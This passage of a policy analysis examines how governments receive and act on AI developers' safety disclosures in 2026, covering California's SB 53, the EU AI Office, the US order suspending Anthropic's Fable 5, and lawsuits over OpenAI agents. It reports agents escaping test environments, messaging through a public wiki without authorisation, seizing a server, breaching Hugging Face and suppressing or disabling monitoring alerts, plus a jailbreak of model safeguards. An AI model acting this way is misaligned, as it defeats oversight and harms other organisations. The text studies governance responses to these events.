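Governments could also protect companies that report promptly. A regulator might agree not to fine a developer on the basis of its own report, much as American aviation regulators do for pilots. The protection should cover only the report, so a company like Hugging Face could still sue over the damage. It should end once someone else makes the event public. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to report the wiki before 4 September.

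## Which governments and institutions use the disclosures?

California has the clearest public link between companies' disclosures and a government decision. The California Report of June 2025 cited test results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had voluntarily published, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about three months later. The bill was already before the legislature when the report came out, but the law adopted much of the report's approach.

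In November 2026 Governor Newsom again drew on disclosures, citing the year's many escapes from test environments to justify proposals for stronger rules. California's Government Operations Agency made the proposals after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, one of whom had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The public knows about most of the escapes because developers announced them or volunteers found traces online. Cal OES could also have drawn on confidential reports, but the public would have no way to tell.

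Officials in both cases could work from public documents. It is much harder to tell whether anyone uses the confidential reports that companies must file.

### Cal OES

Cal OES receives developers' reports through its Cybersecurity Integration Center. In August, the Governor of California (2026) said the state had recently expanded the center's role as its hub for cyber threat intelligence. The center's cybersecurity work should help its staff understand a report about hacking, but it is less clear that they could judge one about pathogen design or about a model that deceived its developer.

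Little is public about who reads the reports. One contributor to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues has joined Cal OES, and two have joined AI developers. These moves show that the state competes with AI developers for specialists, though three people are too few to establish a trend.

The Cal OES page for the portal gives no count of reports received, and the agency's first yearly summary of incidents isn't due until 1 January 2027. As a rough precedent, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* lists under 2025 the center's report on its activities in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, at least six months after that fiscal year ended. SB 53 sets a date for the AI summary, which should prevent a similar wait.

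Even within Cal OES, only staff who need to know may see developers' internal-use summaries, according to the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces. This is sensible, because a thief or competitor could learn a good deal about an unreleased model from a summary. But if only a few cybersecurity staff can open a summary about biology, perhaps none of them will understand it.

The center can reach defenders because it pays for California's public bodies, including local and tribal governments, to join the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network that distributes warnings about cyberattacks. SB 53 doesn't provide for sending a developer's report to a county hospital, but Cal OES could presumably write and send its own advisory on the attack method without naming the company.

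### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office began receiving information from developers in August 2025, five months before SB 53 took effect. For the first year it could not fine anyone, but it held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and companies discuss how to better assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission still calls them its "first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them now that it has enforcement powers.

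A company may speak more freely in a dialogue than in a formal investigation, so dialogue seems a reasonable way for a new regulator to learn. But outsiders can't tell how much it has learned. The Commission's account doesn't mention any test or safeguard that a developer changed because of a dialogue.

In its formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. This account comes from a Commission spokesperson, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The incident reports and dialogues had probably not given the Commission a complete count, since it had to ask for one.

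The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had published such a finding about Astra's written reasoning, so officials may have been following up on a model report, although the Commission has not named its source.

On 16 November the AI Office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, whose members include companies and civil society groups. Two days later the AI Board, made up of officials from the member states, received a similar "stocktaking". These meetings are the best public evidence that an authority receiving developers' reports also briefs other governments on the same subjects. Uuk does not identify the review's sources, so the review could have drawn on confidential filings, published system cards or newspapers.

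Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, told EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Checking computing power would be especially useful because the law uses it to determine which models are presumed to pose a systemic risk. A developer that understated a model's computing power might never enter a dialogue about that model.

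### Governments that run their own tests

Unlike an office that only receives developers' reports, the UK's AISI and the US government's CAISI run their own tests and publish the scores. A developer's report can suggest what to test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together evaluations of more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an international survey of AI risks and policies.

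The institutes still depend on developers to give them access to closed models and switch off the safeguards, but they don't need permission once the developer has posted a model's weights.

The American executive order of June 2026 goes further towards independent measurement. It sets up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, so officials do not have to rely on developers' accounts of them. But the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process is responsible for catching mistakes.

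The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models first. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. An extra assessment would take time, and the order allows at most 30 days of early access, so the centres would need to prepare their tests before a model arrived.

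Even with the extra assessor, a hospital could read Anthropic's possibly biased report on Mythos Preview but not a classified test that contradicted it. The order also lets "trusted partners" in critical infrastructure use some models early, but there are no public criteria for becoming a partner. The federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria, which would at least let a hospital find out whether it could qualify.

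While Europe's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was asking to join Project Glasswing, it could learn from Anthropic's report that the model found serious flaws. But it needed access to the model to look for such flaws in the systems it protects.

### Scientific assessments for governments

Many governments have no testing institute and get their information from summaries such as the International AI Safety Report 2026, which relies on companies' disclosures for some of its main findings. It reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Its evidence on AI in cyberattacks also comes largely from developers. The report cautions that models may recognise when they are being tested.

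Such summaries are slow to cover new disclosures. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. If the next edition appears in February 2027, with no update in between, it will cover that report about ten months after its publication and roughly half a year after the release of GLM-5.3, an open model with similar skills.

The World Internet Conference survey, published in November 2026, is another such summary. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act. The contributors include staff of Chinese developers such as Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. The survey states that its conclusions don't represent any government's position.

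The survey uses an OECD database built from news stories to show that AI incidents are increasing. This database is probably the best international count available, but it misses anything a company reports only in confidence, and the count can rise because journalists have become more interested in AI. For catastrophic risks, the survey relies mainly on expert opinion and tests of models' capabilities, the kind of evidence that developers publish in model reports.

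The survey also uses system cards to grade countries. One measure is whether a country can test AI systems by attacking them, and tests published by domestic companies count as evidence. A country could therefore score well on this measure because its companies publish detailed reports, even if none of its officials have read them.

Summaries can make evidence look stronger than it is, because they draw on each other. The World Internet Conference cites the International AI Safety Report, which cites developers. An official who finds the same claim in all three places may think three groups have confirmed it, when two are repeating what one company wrote. Summaries would be more useful if they showed which findings someone outside the company had checked.

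### How many countries handle incident reports?

The World Internet Conference graded 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and three EU members, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The table counts the countries in the top two of five grades, which the survey describes as having "relatively stable arrangements".

| Area | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring AI risks | 16 |
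| Taking part in international bodies and standards | 14 |
| Disclosure and transparency reports | 10 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | 6 |
| Limits on how companies deploy AI | 5 |

To reach the top two grades for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record since 2024 of receiving or handling a specific AI incident. Only six of the 24 countries have all three. At least ten countries therefore have stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks but less developed ones for handling incident reports.

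The count of six may also overstate the number of separate legal systems, because the survey counts EU law for France, Germany and Italy. If all three are among the six, there are at most four systems. An incident also doesn't have to involve a frontier model, so a regulator could meet the third condition by publishing its response to a faulty chatbot, without having seen a report from OpenAI or Google.

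However, some countries may handle incidents well without publicizing it. The survey counts only published records and cautions that failing to find evidence doesn't prove that an arrangement is missing. The EU's own record was still thin at the cut-off. On 7 September, a week too late to be counted, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the German wiki.

The count of seven countries for cross-border work also depends on a strict definition. A country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and either signed a sharing agreement that covers AI or issued a joint warning with a foreign institution. Two governments that exchanged AI warnings every week but had never held an exercise would not qualify. Even so, at least 11 of the 24 countries fall short on both incident reporting and cross-border work.

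### Why governments don't pool what they know

By September 2026, OpenAI had told several authorities about different events involving its agents. The Commission had a report on the German wiki. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. California had received no incident report under SB 53 about that attack, and its attorney general later subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). An official who had seen everything OpenAI told each authority would have been more likely to notice that agents were repeatedly using other people's computers to communicate.

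The confidentiality rules in SB 53 and the AI Act make it difficult for governments to pool companies' reports. But the rules serve a purpose, because companies would write less in the reports if they expected every government to see them.

Authorities could learn something even from exchanging much less than a full report. The World Internet Conference suggests a few common fields, based on an OECD framework: a description of the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm. For the wiki, one sentence would have been enough: "Agents in a test used a public website to exchange messages that their developer had not authorised." This reveals no trade secret, and officials in California could then have asked OpenAI whether the same had happened elsewhere.

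Agreeing in advance who contacts whom would also help. The survey points to an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization tested how countries would pass on information in a health emergency. A similar exercise could begin with a developer in San Francisco telling Cal OES that its agents had entered a German company's network. If nobody in Sacramento knew which office in Berlin or Brussels to call, the exercise would reveal the gap before a real incident did. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, expects incidents like the Hugging Face attack to recur and notes that they often cross borders. Uuk reports that the EU is raising the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but these are slow forums for agreeing on contacts.

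Governments that share reports still have to compare them. The World Internet Conference notes that the same model can look more or less dangerous depending on the test tasks and on how testers define a risk. It asks evaluators to describe their test conditions and to separate what a model can do from the risk that remains with its safeguards working. Governments preparing for open models mainly need to know what a model can do without safeguards.

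None of this helps an office without people who can interpret the results. Fewer than 40% of the countries in the survey have stable arrangements for testing AI systems by attacking them, which the survey attributes partly to the need for specialist teams and years of investment. California is trying to create more outside expertise through two recent laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

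Cal OES could ask such organisations to help read technical reports, though the legislature might first have to let them see confidential ones. Many of the people qualified to do this work will have worked for a developer or hope to, so the state would need to know who else pays them. New York faces a similar shortage, but its new office will be part of the state's regulator of banks and insurers. If a developer reports a model that can break into payment systems, the office can pass the warning directly to colleagues who supervise the banks.

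## Does a warning help if the government has no power to act on it?

Most offices that receive developers' reports can't order anyone to fix the weaknesses reported. Cal OES, for example, can't order a developer to withhold a model or a hospital to update its software. New York's financial regulator is an exception, because it can tell a bank to fix a weakness that a developer has reported. A warning can still change what happens if defenders prepare, the developer changes course, officials use older legal powers, or legislators pass a new law. The events of 2026 offer some evidence on all four responses, though it is often hard to tell what would have happened without the warning.

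### Preparing defences

Project Glasswing did not need a regulator. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it kept the model off general sale and used the project to give selected organisations access so that they could find flaws in important software. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in one month are the best public sign that this worked.

Large software companies would have done some of this work anyway. They could have searched their code with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made a smaller jump in hacking ability the same month and was publicly available by June. Glasswing gave its members the model as well as the warning, while a hospital outside the project received only published reports. The project is therefore better evidence for giving defenders early access than for publishing reports.

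The announcement also helped prompt federal action. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes Mythos as part of the motivation for the executive order of 2 June, issued 56 days after Anthropic's report. That interval is slightly shorter than the shortest estimate of the open-weight lag and far shorter than the 265 days California took to pass SB 53. The order provides for voluntary testing and creates an "AI security clearinghouse", where developers and critical infrastructure operators are to find and patch software flaws together.

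But the agencies that must carry out the order are weak. One of the three that must set up the tests, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has lost a third of its staff, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The Brennan Center judges that the Treasury, which also has a leading role, understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. President Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days for testing instead of 30 because he was concerned that it would stifle innovation. It is unclear what happens if officials and the developer still disagree after 30 days.

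California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August, 20 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The program is meant to protect state systems and critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI, according to the Governor of California. It builds on executive orders from 2023 and 2026, so the attack may have hastened the program rather than prompted it.

### Changing the developer's plans

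Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Other research continued, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

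The attack on Hugging Face almost certainly caused this pause, but no report to a government did. OpenAI already knew what its agents had done, and so did the public. A compulsory report is more likely to change a developer's plans when the public doesn't know about the problem, because officials can then ask questions that nobody else would.

Competition also limits how much a developer will voluntarily slow down. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web said that only the leading companies are in a position to do so, and doubted that xAI ever would. An open-weight developer trying to catch up has even less reason to slow down.

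Officials can ask a company to delay a release. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market.

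### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release of Fable 5 several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

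On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies had called by the next morning. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. That afternoon the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. These barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off that night.

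The government acted about a day after Amazon's call, without any law written for AI models. It had done nothing after the developer's own notices. The reporting laws played no part, because a way around a model's safeguards counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to serious harm.

The order probably did not make anyone much safer. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's mostly open-weight Kimi series, all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, an attacker could already get this help elsewhere, probably from a downloaded model that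 no order to Anthropic could affect.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and badly wanted its models back on sale. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who saw Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had only asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so outsiders have little evidence from the government's side.

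The dispute ended within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

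Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks (ways of bypassing them). It will send the government its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. That could shorten the delay between misuse and a warning about it, and may be more useful than the shutdown.

The shutdown also hindered preparation. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners. The partners may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

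The order may have had one effect on open-weight models. The US government later accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by copying Fable's answers. Fable 5 was available for only about half of the 37 days between its release and K3's, so if Moonshot relied on the public version, the order left it less time to copy. But this would have been a side effect, and Moonshot released K3 anyway.

### Who should be able to withdraw a model?

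Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump issued an executive order stating that it authorised no mandatory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress thinks the government has created a licensing system anyway, with secret standards and no explicit authority from Congress. It fears that a president could use such a system to punish enemies or favour friends. Some observers suspected a political motive because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, but allies of the administration denied it.

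The Center still accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to grant that power along with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

Such a process would need a standard for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and would score each jailbreak on four questions:

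- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much human effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the technique Amazon found would score low on the first question. To check such a score, officials would need to know what downloadable models can do. CAISI and AISI already test these models, and officials could use the results for this too. The companies drafting the standard also sell the models it would be used to judge, so a government should have the final say on it.

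The episode may make developers less candid. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising its model as a kind of weapon. A company that agrees will describe its next model more mildly, and governments will get a weaker warning.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. One is its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community at large. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from its risky practices.

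The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control while it removed safeguards and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. So a company's published promises can matter in court even when the incident falls outside SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

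Some investigation was likely once Hugging Face announced the break-in and OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI's later disclosures broadened the state's case. Boone notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

Other authorities also started by using general powers. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

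Officials can subpoena documents that no reporting law covers, but they first have to know that something happened. Going to court is also slow. California sued four months after the attack, and an order to change OpenAI's practices could easily come after open models have the abilities its agents showed in July.

### New laws

No American law passed in response to the summer's break-ins has yet taken effect. California has come closest to a plan. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety measures, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked how the state and companies could ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous model.

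The Governor of California released recommendations in November that would let the state act on warnings as well as receive them. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

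The year's disclosures helped make the case for these measures, but the legislature still has to pass them. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI developers, urged Newsom to call a special session or use the powers he already has, Newsroom America reports.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or testing, and by making developers monitor them for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. These changes would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the German wiki, which anyone could edit, or the takeover of OpenAI's own server on 5 July, which gave the best chance of an early warning.

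Critics often accuse companies that ask for regulation of wanting to burden their competitors. Kahn reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Next Web quotes a journalist who complained that OpenAI gets to advertise how well its unreleased models can hack and then take credit for slowing them down.

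OpenAI has something to gain. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, warns of persistent attacks by open models, many of them Chinese, and says people will need "really superior models" to fend them off. OpenAI sells such models. A monitoring duty would also cost a smaller developer proportionally more. But SB 53 applies only to very large training runs, and the amendment would place a new duty on OpenAI itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has often criticised the company, welcomed the specific request. A better objection than self-interest is that OpenAI defined the duty too narrowly.

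### The European power to withdraw models

Unlike American officials, the EU has clear legal power to withdraw a model. As of early December, there was no public sign that the European Commission had used it.

The Commission's power may still have some effect, since a company that could lose the European market has more reason to answer questions. The Commission has had this power for only four months. But in 2026 the American government used an export law to take a model away from European users before the Commission did. How fast a government acts seems to depend at least as much on its willingness as on its formal powers.

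Europeans also had little say. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and its foreign staff presumably lost access with everyone else. A government that relies on warnings about models made abroad can suddenly lose the chance to test them.

### Which measures work against open models?

The table takes the main responses of 2026 and assumes that an open-weight model with the same abilities follows.

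| Response | Protection against the open model |
|---|---|
| Fixing flaws through Glasswing or the federal clearinghouse | Yes, wherever people install the fixes |
| OpenAI's pause in training | Little, unless the open developer copies OpenAI's models |
| The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Little, beyond a possible delay to copying |
| California's suit | None against attackers, but it may deter companies from testing any model carelessly |
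| Independent testing before release, as California proposes | Some, if the law reaches the open developer |
| An emergency shutdown or an EU withdrawal | Only where a company within reach hosts the model |

Fixing software gives people the longest-lasting protection. It requires money, staff and sometimes power over the organisations at risk, but no power over AI developers. A government that can't block a model can still set security standards for hospitals or pay to replace their equipment.

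A power to block models is still valuable while only closed developers have a dangerous capability, and it could stop a developer from posting weights. Blocking a model would help most if the government used the delay to prepare. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 achieved very little, partly because it also took a tool away from defenders.

### Reporting without enforcement in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

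The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that failure. NASA runs it and has no power over airlines or pilots. Its analysts read reports from pilots, controllers and others and alert the people who can fix the problem. The owner of a confusing chart or a badly marked runway is often obvious and usually has no reason to resist fixing it.

The two million reports sent to NASA's aviation safety reporting system show that people are willing to use it, but not how many crashes it has prevented. NASA can't ground an aircraft, but the Federal Aviation Administration can. The lesson is that the office collecting reports doesn't need power over the people who file them, as long as someone else can act on serious ones.

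Aviation's voluntary reporting may not work for AI, because few American railway companies joined a similar system and AI developers lack the protection from punishment that pilots get.

### Assigning the response in advance

An airline knows who should respond to a report about its charts, but it is much less obvious who should act when a developer finds that its model can design a pathogen. The coordinated disclosure scheme by O'Brien and colleagues leaves that choice to a government coordinator, whereas Anthropic chose the defenders itself in Glasswing.

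*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) extends the scheme with ideas from banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked individual banks and overlooked risks building up across all of them. Mehta sees the same gap in AI, where a jailbreak found at one company may work at several others before any of them reacts. The proposal covers models that developers use internally and has two layers.

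The first layer would send reports to standing groups of defenders, one each for hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree in advance on what to do, such as isolating a network, revoking access or taking the matter to the National Security Council. Members from the company that filed a report would step aside.

On 5 July, for example, OpenAI could have reported that agents had taken over an internal server. The loss-of-control group would already have had a plan for agents that acquire resources without permission, and could have advised OpenAI to keep its tests offline until someone had read the agents' messages. Following this advice might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face six days later. But Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, so OpenAI could have ignored the advice or never filed the report.

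The second layer makes developers take more precautions as a model becomes riskier. One measure estimates how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computation used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely used model in the industry. If connecting a model to more systems raises *R* from 0.01 to 0.1, the score rises tenfold, and the developer might have to restrict the model's tools or commission another audit.

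A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model fail, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours of fully independent testing count as 100 if the testers can examine the model's internals, but as only 20 if they have an ordinary user's access. A developer could therefore improve its score by giving outside testers more access. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

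The weak point is reach, *R*. OpenAI thought its agents were confined to an offline environment, so it would have entered a value close to zero just before they attacked another company. Mehta sets a minimum *R* for very capable models, which would help, but nobody knows how high that minimum should be. The measures are also untested.

Mehta suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could receive the reports, although it has no mandate to require them. But the same bureau issued the order against Fable 5, and a developer may hesitate to send a voluntary report to an office that can shut its model down within a day. Aviation avoids this problem by having NASA collect the reports while another agency enforces the rules. CAISI might be a better choice than the bureau for the same reason.

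Once a developer posts a model's weights, the second layer stops working for that model. The standing groups would still be useful. The hacking group could tell hospitals which equipment to disconnect first, whether the warning came from a closed developer or from a test of a model that anyone can download.
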